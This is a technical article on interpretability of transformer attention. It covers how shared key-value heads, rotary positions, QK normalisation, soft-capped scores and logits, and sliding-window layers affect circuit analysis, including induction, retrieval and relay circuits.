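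Converting a model with ordinary attention so that its heads share keys and values takes less compute than training a new one. Ainslie and colleagues converted T5 models by averaging the key matrices within each group of heads, and likewise the value matrices, then continuing training for 5% of the original number of steps. On their benchmarks, the largest T5 model averaged 47.2 with full attention, 47.1 after conversion to eight groups and 46.6 after conversion to a single group. Conversion therefore barely reduced performance, but these scores don't show whether the model's circuits also survived.

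Ainslie and colleagues tested only quality and speed, and nobody seems to have published a circuit analysis of a converted model next to its parent. A Pythia model would suit this comparison better than T5, which has a separate encoder that Ainslie and colleagues left unshared. The averaging step has no special meaning for circuits, because the entries of each head's value vectors are arbitrary, so much of the repair has to happen during the extra training. The parent should therefore get the same 5% of extra training before anyone compares the two.

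Converting a model to shared keys and values preserves the numbering of its query heads, which makes it easier to compare with its parent. If heads 0 to 7 of a layer form a group in the converted model, the same eight heads exist in the parent with separate keys and values. An experimenter can silence each query head individually in both models, then all eight together, replacing outputs with their averages and recording the loss on ordinary text each time. If sharing concentrates circuits, the converted model should break after silencing fewer individual query heads than its parent. If the models differ only when KV groups in the converted model are compared with single heads in the parent, the apparent concentration comes from counting each group as one head.

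## What happens to the QK circuit under rotary positions, normalised queries and keys, and capped logits?

When heads share keys and values, the attention score is still the dot product of a query and a key, as in GPT-2. Many later models also change the score. Rotary embeddings make it depend on the distance between the two tokens, QK normalisation rescales the query and the key before their dot product, and soft-capping limits how large the result can get. All three changes come before the softmax, so they complicate the QK circuit but leave the OV circuit as it was. Given the attention pattern $A$, a head still adds $\sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV}\, x_j$ to the residual stream, with the same fixed OV matrix for every pair of tokens.

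### One QK matrix for each distance

GPT-2 adds a position vector to the stream at the input. Write $e_i$ for the content of token $i$ and $p_i$ for its position vector, and leave out whatever earlier layers have added. The score between destination $i$ and source $j$ then has four parts:

$$(e_i+p_i)^T W_{QK}\,(e_j+p_j) = e_i^T W_{QK}\, e_j + e_i^T W_{QK}\, p_j + p_i^T W_{QK}\, e_j + p_i^T W_{QK}\, p_j$$

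A rotary model has no position vectors. Each head computes its queries and keys from the stream as usual, splits them into pairs of entries, and turns each pair through an angle proportional to the token's position, like the hand of a clock. Write $R(i)$ for the rotation at position $i$. In the dot product, only the difference between the two rotations remains:

$$s_{ij} = \big(R(i)\,W_Q x_i\big)^T \big(R(j)\,W_K x_j\big) = x_i^T\, W_Q^T\, R(j-i)\, W_K\, x_j$$

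With rotary positions, there is one QK matrix for each distance $\delta = j-i$, given by $W_{QK}(\delta) = W_Q^T R(\delta) W_K$. The matrix $R(\delta)$ rotates pairs of dimensions at different speeds. In the standard recipe, set out in *Momentum Attention* (2026), pair $m$ turns by $\theta_m = 10000^{-2(m-1)/d}$ radians per token. In a head with 64 dimensions, the fastest pair completes a turn in about six tokens and the slowest in about 47,000.

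These matrices are closely related. Let $Q_m$ and $K_m$ be the two rows of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ that produce pair $m$, and let $J$ be a quarter turn. Then

$$W_{QK}(\delta) = \sum_m \cos(\delta\theta_m)\, Q_m^T K_m + \sin(\delta\theta_m)\, Q_m^T J K_m$$

For a 64-dimensional head, 64 fixed matrices of rank at most two therefore give the QK matrix at every distance. The formula also shows that, as *Momentum Attention* points out, rotary positions multiply the match between contents, whereas GPT-2's position vectors add to the score.

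In a rotary model, the 2021 framework's QK circuit, $W_Q^T W_K$, gives the score of a token attending to itself, the case $\delta = 0$. It is the wrong matrix for every other distance, so it can't be used to read off which tokens attend to which. The size of the error depends on the head. If a head matches tokens through its slowest-rotating pairs of dimensions, a few hundred tokens of distance hardly change the matrix. In the fastest pair, the cosine term changes sign within two tokens.

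At any one distance, the score is still bilinear, meaning linear in the destination's vector and in the source's. Several recent methods depend on this. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) writes the stream at a layer's input as the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, which splits a score into one term for each pair of components. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) instead writes the weights $W_Q$ and $W_K$ as sums of rank-one pieces, so the QK matrix becomes a sum over pairs of pieces, each with one number for how strongly the two interact. With rotary positions, that number depends on distance.

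*RoVE* (2026) points out that, in a whole head with rotary positions, the attention pattern depends on position only through the offset, the OV circuit stays a single fixed matrix, and the tensor product $A \otimes W_{OV}$ from the 2021 framework survives. *RoVE* proposes making the values depend on relative position too, which would replace the single OV matrix with a family of matrices.

### Previous-token heads and position information

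A previous-token head has to prefer the token just before the current one, whatever the two tokens are. In GPT-2, the last of the four terms can do this alone if $p_i^T W_{QK}\, p_{i-1}$ is large at every position. A rotary model has no such term, so the preference has to come from something that all tokens have in common. Suppose that every query contains the same vector $\bar q$, and every key the same vector $\bar k$, on top of whatever varies between tokens. These constant parts contribute $\bar q^T R(j-i)\,\bar k$, which depends on distance alone. If training makes $\bar k$ equal to $R(1)\,\bar q$, the contribution is

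$$\sum_m r_m^2 \cos\big((j-i+1)\,\theta_m\big)$$

where $r_m$ is the length of $\bar q$ in pair $m$. This peaks at $j = i-1$, the previous token.

Fast pairs are much better than slow ones at singling out the previous token. A pair that turns one radian per token contributes $r^2$ at the previous token and $0.54\,r^2$ at the positions on either side. A pair that turns 0.01 radians per token contributes $0.99995\,r^2$ at those positions, so its $r^2$ would have to be about 9,000 times larger to produce the same preference. The fastest pair alone barely separates the previous token from the one six positions further back, where it has almost completed a turn and its cosine is 0.96. The next pair turns 0.75 radians per token and has a cosine of −0.21 at that position, so a few fast pairs together single out the previous token.

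Trained models fit this account. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) found a previous-token head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B, and a head in the last layer that makes each token attend to itself. Both relied mostly on the highest frequencies, and heavy use of these frequencies was a consistent sign that a head's attention pattern was purely positional.

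*Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the positional part of a head's score from the average query and the average key. For each pair of dimensions that rotate together, it computes how the dot product of these averages changes as the query rotates away from the key. In pairs where the average is long, it represents individual vectors well because nearly all of them point the same way. It does not represent vectors far from the average, which often belong to attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention whatever their content.

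Proteins normally begin with the amino acid methionine. *Retrieval and competition* (2026) traces how a protein model predicts it at the first position through a head that attends to the start-of-sequence marker. When the study cut the model down to a minimal circuit and removed the rotations that encode position, the circuit still predicted methionine at the first position but also predicted it everywhere else. The rotations had therefore been suppressing the prediction at later positions in that circuit. The minimal circuit exaggerates their role, because other components in the full model can also distinguish the first position from later ones.

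GPT-2's heads can also copy position vectors from one token to another, which makes the second induction algorithm possible. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a head at the second "cat" attends to the first one, at position $j$, and writes $W_{OV}\,p_j$ into the stream. A later head reads this through its query and attends to position $j+1$, where "sat" is, if the following term is large:

$$\big(W_{OV}^{\text{dup}}\, p_j\big)^T\, W_{QK}\; p_{j+1}$$

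Rotary models do not rotate the value $W_V x_j$, so the same head would copy only the content of "cat", which the second "cat" already has. The algorithm fails unless earlier heads have written something into the residual stream that distinguishes positions, such as the identity of the neighbouring token.

Induction through a previous-token head does exactly that, and it carries over to rotary models. The score gains the term

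$$x_i^T\, W_Q^T\, R(j-i)\, W_K\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, x_{j-1}$$

An induction head should work at any distance, but rotary positions make its match score depend on distance. The match therefore fits best in the pairs of dimensions that rotate slowly. After 1,000 tokens, the slowest pair of a 64-dimensional head has turned by only 0.13 radians, which lowers the score of a match in that pair by about 1%. So one would expect induction heads to use the slow pairs and previous-token heads to use the fast ones.

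### Normalised queries and keys

QK normalisation is meant to prevent a training problem in which queries and keys can grow until the softmax gives almost all the weight to one token. Henry, Dachapally and colleagues (2020), in *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers*, give the example of three scores of 760, 752 and 750. The scores differ by only about 1%, but the softmax depends only on their absolute differences, so the first token receives 99.96% of the weight. They replaced the dot product with the cosine of the angle between query and key. Because a cosine lies between −1 and 1, too narrow a range for the softmax to effectively exclude any token, they multiplied it by a learned number $g$.

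In *One QK Channel, Many Sources*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied models that train normally in 16-bit arithmetic for a while and then collapse, and found that QK normalisation can prevent the collapse. When they injected rounding errors into the gradients of only the MLP and value weights, the query weights still grew out of control. All four unprotected runs collapsed, while none of the four runs with QK normalisation did. Rotary positions only delayed the collapse. Under an untreated fault, models with rotary positions and RMSNorm collapsed at steps 13,300 and 13,700, and models without the rotary positions collapsed at steps 1,400 and 1,900.

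Current models mostly use RMSNorm with a learned gain for each dimension. Collect the gains in diagonal matrices $G_Q$ and $G_K$, and write $\rho(z) = \sqrt{\lVert z\rVert^2/d_{\text{head}} + \epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The score is then

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^T\, \big[\,W_Q^T G_Q\, R(j-i)\, G_K W_K\,\big]\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\;\rho(W_Q x_i)\;\rho(W_K x_j)}$$

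The numerator has the same form as before, since one can fold the gains into the weights. The new denominator contains one number for the destination and one for the source. Both depend on the input, so the score is no longer bilinear.

QK normalisation can change the attention pattern even though layer normalisation has already fixed the size of the stream vector. A stream vector of standard size can still give a short query if most of it lies in directions that $W_Q$ ignores. Without QK normalisation, a short query gives weak scores and nearly even attention. QK normalisation stretches the query to full length, so the small component that $W_Q$ picked up determines the pattern.

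### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a head has two dimensions, no rotation, a gain of $g = 1$, and a normalised query of $(1, 0)$. Two earlier components write to the source token. Component A contributes $(3, 0)$ to the key and component B contributes $(0, 4)$, so the key is $(3, 4)$, with length 5.

Without normalisation, the score is 3, all of it from A. With normalisation, the score is $3/5 = 0.6$. Removing B shortens the key to $(3, 0)$ and raises the score to 1. Doubling A's output raises the score from 0.6 to only $6/\sqrt{52} \approx 0.83$, rather than doubling it to 1.2. A's contribution depends on how much B writes, even though B's output is at right angles to the query.

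The usual remedy is to freeze the norm by treating the length from the actual run, 5, as a constant. Each component then has a definite share of the score, and the shares add up to the true total. One could also differentiate through the norm and multiply each component's output by the gradient of the score.

| Method | Component A | Component B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen norm | +0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
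| Gradient through the norm | +0.384 | −0.384 | 0 |
| Loss of score when one removes the component | +0.6 | −0.4 | |

Freezing the norm recovers path expansion for one input, so all the methods that split a score between pairs of earlier components work again, with the weights $W_Q^T G_Q R(j-i) G_K W_K$ and two fixed scalars. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), which attributes attention scores to low-rank features that queries and keys share, would also need to freeze the norm for its attributions to add up to the score in a normalised head.

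Freezing the norms hides component B's effect. B has a share of zero, yet removing it changes the score by 0.4. With a gain of 10 and one competing token that scores 6, removing B would raise the source token's attention weight from 50% to 98%. B also lengthens the key, which dilutes the token's match with every query that doesn't point in B's direction. An experimenter who relies on frozen norms to find a circuit can therefore miss a component that works by making other signals relatively smaller, while an ablation would find it.

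As the gradient row shows, gradient attributions for a normalised key always add up to zero (up to the tiny $\epsilon$), because rescaling the whole key leaves the score unchanged. They describe which components raise the score at the expense of others, but they can't be read as shares of the score.

Layer normalisation already produced a variable scalar of this kind in the 2021 framework. The scalar from normalising queries and keys is likely to be harder to handle, because one component can supply much of a key with 64 or 128 entries but usually supplies only a small share of a residual stream with thousands.

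### What the sizes of queries and keys do

In an ordinary head, the score is the product of the query's length, the key's length and the cosine between them. Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Without QK-Normalization*, argue that the two lengths carry information that normalisation destroys. Lengthening a query multiplies all the scores in its row, so it acts as a temperature: a long query concentrates attention on the best match, and a short one spreads it. Lengthening a key multiplies the scores in its column, so it acts as a salience signal that makes a token stand out to many queries at once. (It does so only for queries with a positive match. For the others, a longer key lowers the score.)

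One experiment tested whether models use key lengths by exchanging them between sequences at the same position, leaving the key directions unchanged. In models with 190 million parameters, this raised the loss by 0.188 with standard attention and by 0.00012 with QK normalisation. The larger increase is good evidence that the standard model depends on key lengths. The smaller one follows almost directly from the definition of QK normalisation, since normalised keys have nearly equal lengths and exchanging those lengths changes very little.

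Whether the loss of this signal makes a model worse is a separate matter. Tao and colleagues trained matched models of five sizes with standard attention, with QK normalisation, and with their own replacement, QK-MAP. Their validation losses were:

| Parameters | Standard | QK normalisation | QK-MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190M | 4.19 | 4.10 | 3.98 |
| 370M | 3.54 | 3.52 | 3.45 |
| 760M | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.13 |
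| 1B | 3.09 | 3.09 | 3.07 |
| 7B | 2.89 | 2.90 | 2.86 |

Normalising queries and keys improved the loss in the two smallest models and made almost no difference in the others, so models do not seem to need the lengths of these vectors. They could, for example, express a key's salience through its direction. If all queries share a constant part, a key that points towards it scores higher with every query. This would help circuit analysis, because the salience signal would appear in the numerator of the score, where one can trace it to the components that wrote it.

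QK-MAP had the lowest loss at every size, but it is the worst of the three for circuit analysis. It passes the residual stream through sines and cosines at learned frequencies before applying the query and key matrices, so every coordinate of a query is a nonlinear function of the stream, much like the output of an MLP. Freezing one scalar doesn't turn the query back into a sum over earlier components.

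Other remedies act on training and leave the finished model's score as a plain dot product, which is bilinear. Anson and Aitchison (2025), in *Controlling changes to attention logits*, slow the learning of the query weights as the key weights grow, and vice versa. QK clip, one of the methods they compare with theirs, shrinks the weights whenever a head's scores pass a threshold. In 1-billion-parameter models with ordinary attention, Anson and Aitchison's method did slightly worse than QK normalisation. In models with multi-head latent attention, it was the best of the methods they considered practical. They regard QK normalisation as unsuitable there because the software avoids building the full keys that would need normalising (the problem that Han and colleagues set out to solve). Anson and Aitchison's runs lasted only 5,000 steps, so it is unclear how well these results hold over a full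 training run.

### Capped attention scores

Soft-capping replaces a score $s$ with $c\tanh(s/c)$, which can never exceed $c$ in size. With $c = 50$:

| Score before the cap | Score after the cap | Effect of one extra point before the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 38.1 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 48.2 | 0.07 |

The cap leaves small scores almost unchanged but squeezes large ones together, which makes attention more even. Suppose two sources score 100 and 90. Without a cap, the second gets less than 0.01% of the weight. With the cap, the scores become 48.2 and 47.3, and the second gets about 30%.

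With the cap, attention depends on the scores themselves, not only on the differences between them. Henry and colleagues' scores of 760, 752 and 750 all become 50 under this cap, so the three tokens share the attention equally, whereas 12, 4 and 2, which have the same differences, barely change. In a capped model, unlike in GPT-2, an analyst therefore can't ignore a term that raises every score in a row by the same amount. The cap never changes which source has the highest score, though, because tanh is increasing. The simplest approach is to decompose the score before the cap, where the earlier algebra holds, and treat the cap as part of the softmax.

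In a normally trained model, a cap of 50 should seldom matter. If all the other scores are equal, a head puts 90% of its attention on one token out of 224 when that token's score is only 7.6 higher. *Methods of Improving LLM Training Stability* (Rybakov, Chrzanowski et al., 2024) tested a cap of 50 in models with 830 million parameters. The researchers raised the learning rate until training diverged, then trained the more stable designs at a normal rate to compare their perplexity.

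| Method | Highest learning rate that converged | Perplexity at the normal rate (±0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.006 | 11.19 |
| Soft-capping | 0.04 | 11.24 |
| QK normalisation | 0.04 | 10.84 |
| Both | 0.06 | 11.00 |

The cap made training much more stable but did not change perplexity, which suggests that it has little effect until something goes wrong. Its effect should be even smaller with QK normalisation, because a 64-dimensional head with gains of 1 can't produce a score above 8, which the cap reduces only to 7.9. The cap's apparent benefit in the combined model therefore means either that the gains had grown well beyond 1 or that the difference was luck, which is possible because Rybakov and colleagues used a single initialisation seed.

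Google's Gemma models have used both soft-capping and QK normalisation. Anson and Aitchison cite Gemma 2 as an example of soft-capping, and Rybakov and colleagues note that it has no QK normalisation. Tao and colleagues list Gemma 3 among the models that normalise queries and keys. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) introduces a newer family with 2.3 to 31 billion parameters. A Hugging Face configuration file for one Gemma 4 model lists no cap among its attention settings but sets a cap of 30 on the final logits.

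### Capped final logits

A final-logit cap applies the same function to the scores for the next token. This affects logit attribution, one of the most common tools of circuit analysis, which splits a token's logit into the contributions of individual heads and MLPs. The split works because the unembedding is linear and the scalar of the last normalisation is frozen. With a cap, the split still works for the logits before the cap, but not for the logits that the model outputs.

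The IOI experiments measured the difference between the logits of the right and wrong names. Suppose the two logits are 10 and 5 before a cap of 30. After the cap, their difference is 4.7. If a component adds 15 to both, they become 25 and 20. Without a cap, this would leave the relative odds of the two names unchanged. With the cap, the difference falls to 3.0, so the component has weakened the model's preference for the right name without directly favouring either name.

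The same patching experiment can therefore give different results depending on whether the logits are measured before or after the cap. The logits before the cap suit attribution, because contributions add up there. The logits after the cap determine the model's probabilities, so experiments on behaviour should use those. Comparing logit differences between models needs care, because a difference of 3 after the cap may correspond to a difference of 5 before it.

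### Do these changes help or hinder the formation of circuits?

Researchers have mostly measured loss and stability, and there is little evidence on how particular heads develop. In a small translation model, Henry and colleagues showed four heads whose attention was more spread out with normalisation, but they said the comparison was not systematic. Tao and colleagues inserted relevant evidence into distracting text and measured how strongly their 7B models attended to it from the end of the question. With one piece of evidence, the ratio of attention on evidence to attention on distractors was 0.272 for standard attention and 0.238 for QK normalisation. With three pieces, the ratios were about equal (0.418 and 0.415). These are averages over all layers, so they might not reveal a few heads in both models that retrieve the evidence very precisely.

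The most direct experiment is in Liao and Liang (2026), *Shortcut Before Circuit*. They trained 26-million-parameter models with rotary positions and QK normalisation on an artificial language. Each document assigns values to items, changes the value of one item, and ends with a question about that item's current value. Rotary positions make it easy for a model to copy the value at a fixed distance from the end, a shortcut that is sometimes correct. Solving the task properly requires a retrieval circuit that finds the right item.

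Liao and Liang varied the initial value of the learned gain in two settings, one where the circuit normally forms quickly and one where it forms slowly. They tested for the circuit by checking whether the model correctly repeats an item's earlier values, but did not identify the heads.

| Setting | Initial gain of 2 | Initial gain of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast: old value repeated 16 times | circuit by step 1,000 | circuit by step 1,000 |
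| Slow: old value repeated 3 times | circuit by step 5,000 | no circuit in 16,000 steps |

Both random seeds gave the same result in all four cases. With an initial gain of 1, the slow models ended at 9% and 19% accuracy, close to the 14% that the shortcut can reach.

Liao and Liang had expected a low gain to cause trouble because it limits the scores. In their 64-dimensional heads, an initial gain of 1 caps the score at 8, barely above the gap of 7.6 that confident retrieval requires, so a head would need to match its target almost perfectly and be almost unrelated to everything else. But their measurements count against this explanation. The gains changed during training, and by the end the two failed models could produce scores of up to 22.9 and 36.9, far more than they needed. In the fast setting, the circuit formed by step 1,000, when the limit could not yet have moved far from 8. They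 leave the cause open and suggest recording the gains throughout training, since they had saved only the final values.

They did not train a model without normalisation, but they calculated that its scores would start out about as widely spread as those of a model with an initial gain of 1. Its queries and keys could then grow by different amounts for different tokens, which a gain shared by all tokens doesn't allow.

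## How does long-range information travel when most layers see only a sliding window?

Rotary positions and normalisation change how strongly one token attends to another, but a sliding window rules out attention between most pairs of tokens. In a local layer with window $w$, a mask lets each token attend only to itself and the $w-1$ tokens before it.

GPT-2 and the toy models of 2021 use full attention in every layer, but not every model of that period did. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) explains that GPT-3 copied GPT-2's architecture, except that its layers alternate between dense attention and attention within a local band. This pattern resembles the one in *Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers* (2019). That paper found that most layers of a 128-layer image model with full attention attended sparsely, while several had clearly global patterns. The paper therefore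 proposed fixed sparse patterns that still connect all positions over several layers.

Later open models arrange their windows in different ways:

| Model | Window of the local layers | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (2023) | 4,096 | all 32 layers local |
| Gemma 2 (2024) | 4,096 | local and global layers alternate |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | 1,024 | five local layers, then one global |
| gpt-oss (2025) | 128 | local and global layers alternate |
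| Muse Glimmer 30B (2026) | 2,048 | three local layers, then one global |

*Gemma 2* (2024) reports that the model's global layers span 8,192 tokens. The global layers in OpenAI's two gpt-oss models span 131,072 tokens, and the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) traces the alternation between sliding-window and global layers back to GPT-3. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a Meta model whose global layers have no rotary positions.

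The windows are meant to save memory, because a local layer never needs to store more than $w$ keys and values per KV group. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the cache adds 60% to the memory needed by a model with 2 billion parameters and a context of 32,000 tokens if every layer is global. With one global layer for every three local ones and a window of 1,024, it adds less than 15%. The Gemma team also found that raising the ratio to seven local layers per global layer barely changed perplexity. This is weak evidence about long-range circuits, though, because perplexity averages over all tokens and a model can predict most of them from nearby text.

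### What a window does to path expansion

In path expansion, a route through several heads carries the product of their attention patterns and the product of their OV matrices. If head $h$ is in a local layer, its pattern is zero outside a band:

$$A^h_{ij} = 0 \quad \text{unless} \quad 0 \le i-j \le w-1$$

Multiplying two such patterns gives a band twice as wide, and for $n$ local heads in successive layers

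$$\big(A^{h_n}\cdots A^{h_2}A^{h_1}\big)_{ij} = 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad i-j > n(w-1)$$

Every term of the expansion with too few local heads is therefore zero for a distant source token. The sliding window doesn't change the OV matrices or the attention scores for pairs inside the window.

The limit of $n(w-1)$ also covers influence through queries and keys, because a local layer computes each token's new vector only from the $w$ vectors in its window. Each layer can therefore extend the dependence by at most $w-1$ positions. *LT2* (2026) proves the limit by induction on the number of layers, and *Thinking Outside the Box* (DeLise and Cromelin, 2026) derives the same formula. Jiang and colleagues count $w$ positions per layer instead of $w-1$ and give Mistral 7B a theoretical span of about 131,000 tokens. The model's context length is 8,192, so two local layers are enough to connect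 the last token to every earlier one except the first.

### A fact 10,000 tokens back

Suppose a text contains a fact at position 1,000 and a question about it at position 11,000. A single head in a global layer can attend from the question to the fact if the model's context is long enough.

With only local layers and $w = 4{,}096$, each step covers at most 4,095 positions. Two steps cover 8,190, which is too short, so the fact needs at least three local layers and two intermediate tokens. The first intermediate token must lie between positions 2,810 and 5,095, and the second between 6,905 and 9,190. The matching term in the path expansion is

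$$\big(A^{h_3}A^{h_2}A^{h_1}\big) \otimes W_U\, W_{OV}^{h_3}W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}\, W_E$$

The same distance requires 5 local layers with Muse Glimmer's window, 10 with Gemma 3's and 79 with that of gpt-oss.

The two routes also differ in when the model selects the fact. A global head's query comes from the question, so the head can search 10,000 tokens for the relevant one. The relay's first two heads act at tokens before the question, and because tokens can't attend to later ones, the question can't affect what these heads copy. A relay is therefore more plausible for information that will obviously matter later, such as a document's topic or a password introduced as a password, than for an arbitrary detail.

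A mixed route is also possible. A local head could copy the fact to a nearby token, such as the end of its sentence, and a global head could then read it from there without attending to the token that states the fact.

### Does a signal survive the relay?

Some researchers argue that stacked windows carry information much less far than the formula allows. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* summarises one such argument, which concludes that the effective reach is about one window regardless of depth. *Stacking SWA Notes*, by lxyuan0420, explains the reasoning, which comes from an article by Guangxuan Xiao. In each layer, the residual connection preserves a share $\alpha$ of a token's vector, and attention supplies the remaining $1-\alpha$. Information from $d$ tokens back must pass through attention about $d/w$ times, so its influence shrinks to roughly $(1-\alpha)^{d/w}$.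 With $\alpha = 0.95$, its influence after three passes through attention is about 1/8,000.

*Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) also argues that effective reach grows much more slowly than theoretical reach, and compares this with similar results for deep convolutional networks.

This argument assumes that attention mixes tokens diffusely, but a trained head can put almost all its attention on one token. In the example above, if three heads each put 90% of their attention on the right token, the fact's weight in the product of the patterns is $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. If they spread their attention evenly over the window, it is about 0.00004, even after adding up all 2.6 million routes. The OV matrices can also amplify what they copy. So the decay formula is a reasonable default for information that no head specifically transports, but it doesn't rule out a relay circuit,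 and experiments are needed to tell whether training produces one.

### Induction when the repeat is outside the window

In the first step of the induction circuit, the previous-token head at "sat" attends to "cat", one position back, so any local layer can do it. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) points out that a local head that can attend only to the preceding position doesn't need a position encoding for this.

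The second step depends on how far apart the repeats are. If the second "cat" comes $p$ tokens after the first, the induction head has to attend back $p-1$ positions. A local layer can do this when $p \le w$. For longer gaps, a single head can do this only in a global layer, while the previous-token head can be in any earlier layer, local or global.

Consider a model with 30 layers, the first of them local. Without windows, 435 pairs of layers could hold the circuit. For repeats beyond the window, this leaves:

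| Schedule | Layers of the previous-token head → layer of the induction head | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 1→2, 1–3→4, 1–5→6, and so on up to 1–29→30 | 225 |
| Five to one | 1–5→6, 1–11→12, 1–17→18, 1–23→24, 1–29→30 | 85 |

The second row is for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists its global layers as 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30, so a long-range induction head can appear no earlier than layer 6.

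Muse Glimmer's global layers don't use rotary positions, so each head in them has the same QK matrix at every distance, as in the original 2021 framework. This suits an induction head, whose match should not depend on distance. But a global head can't prefer the previous token unless earlier local layers have written position information into the residual stream, so previous-token heads are probably in the local layers. Gemma 3 keeps rotary positions in its global layers but slows the rotations. The global layers use a rotary base 100 times larger than the local layers do, and in the three larger models the Gemma team slowed the global rotations by a further factor of 8 to extend the context. In those models, the slowest pairs of dimensions in the global layers therefore rotate nearly 800 times more slowly than those in the local layers.

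In Mistral 7B, no single head can find a repeat more than 4,096 tokens back. A relay across layers would have to carry the pair "cat, sat" forward before "cat" recurs, along with every other pair of words that might recur. That could work for a few pairs but probably not for a whole text.

When a local induction head's target lies outside its window, the head still attends to something, because softmax weights add up to one, and adds the result to the residual stream. The gpt-oss models avoid this with a learned bias in each head's softmax that lets the head attend to nothing.

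### Short prompts can't tell local from global layers

When a prompt is shorter than the window, the sliding-window mask excludes no earlier tokens, so a local layer behaves exactly like a global one, apart from any difference in position encoding. The IOI sentences have fewer than 30 tokens, and most circuit studies of Gemma and Mistral use similarly short prompts, so their results can't show how these models handle long-range information.

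The usual test for induction heads may be too short to detect the limits of a sliding window. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) scores heads on a sequence of 1,000 tokens repeated twice. The head has to attend back 999 positions, which fits in Gemma 3's window of 1,024, so a local head could get a perfect score and still fail on a repeat 2,000 tokens back. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* found induction heads in layers 4, 15, 17 and 22 of Gemma-2-2B. Local and global layers alternate in that model, so both kinds contain induction heads, but their scores don't show which heads work beyond the local window of 4,096 tokens.

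Readers of studies on "Mistral 7B" also need to check which version was used. According to *Can formal argumentative reasoning enhance LLMs performances?* (2024), version 0.2 of the instruction-tuned model has a 32,000-token context and no sliding window.

### Retrieval heads

The best evidence on long prompts concerns retrieval heads, which copy requested information from far back in the text to the current position. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) found a small number of them in each of four model families. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) notes that masking these heads sharply reduces accuracy on long texts, while masking other heads does not. It also distinguishes them from induction heads, which match a repeated token instead of finding the passage that answers a question.

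Models without windows learn a similar division of labour. In Alibaba's Qwen3 models, *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) found that a minority of heads, mostly in later layers, can retrieve information from distant tokens, while the rest rely mainly on nearby tokens or attention sinks. This may be why designers can restrict most layers to a window with little loss in performance.

For models with windows, researchers have mostly assumed the division of labour between local and global layers without testing it. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) looked for retrieval heads in Gemma 3 only in the global layers, and *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) scored 56 global heads in a Gemma model but all 1,152 heads in a Qwen model. Searching only global layers is reasonable for finding direct attention over long distances, but neither study could have found local heads that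 prepare the information or pass it on.

The most controlled study is Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi's *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026). They trained models of 0.6 and 3 billion parameters with 512-token windows and three local layers for each global layer. They trained first on sequences of 4,096 tokens, then on sequences of 262,144. In the smaller models, they varied the number and width of the global heads while keeping the total size of the attention layers the same.

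| Width of each global head | Retrieval heads after short sequences | After long sequences | In both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| 256 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| 512 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 5.0 |

These numbers are averages over three training runs. Most of the retrieval heads existed before the models saw any long sequences, although the 4,096-token sequences they had already seen were eight windows long.

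Tokui and colleagues also repeated the long-sequence training with all query, key, value and output matrices frozen. Retrieval scores still rose by 4.0 points for heads of width 256 and by 7.4 points for heads of width 512, but did not rise for heads of width 128. Training the matrices as well added only about 2 points in each case. For the wider heads, most of the improvement must have come from changes in the heads' inputs, since their $W_Q^T W_K$ and $W_{OV}$ stayed the same. MLPs, embeddings and normalisation gains could all have contributed. They looked for retrieval heads only in the global layers and did not examine whether the local heads help.

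### Evidence for relays

DeLise and Cromelin tested relays directly, though only through the models' answers. They fed prompts to five models one token at a time and kept only the most recent 512 keys and values in every layer, which in effect gives each layer a window. Each prompt contained a secret code, then filler, then a question about the code. They compared the model's logits for four candidate answers, so guessing gives 25%.

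In the table below, the code is too far back for the final token to attend to it. Distances are measured from the start of the last 512 tokens. In the third test, an instruction at least 512 tokens before the code specifies where the code will appear.

| Model | Code 2 tokens outside | Code 10 tokens outside, longer introduction | Code 32–256 tokens outside, distant instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
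| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32% | near chance | near chance |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47% | near chance | near chance |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 56% | near chance |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 89% | 40% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 100% | 96% | 63% |

When the models instead processed only the last 512 tokens from scratch, they scored near chance in these cases, so later tokens must have carried information about the code. The two highest-scoring models are also the two with built-in windows, which suggests that training with windows encourages relays. But the five models also differ in size, data and precision, and DeLise and Cromelin say their comparison can't isolate the cause.

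The test also favours relays. The prompts label the code as secret, and some are introduced as a memory test, which cues the model to carry the code forward through later tokens. One intermediate token is always enough to carry the code, whereas the fact in the 10,000-token example needs two.

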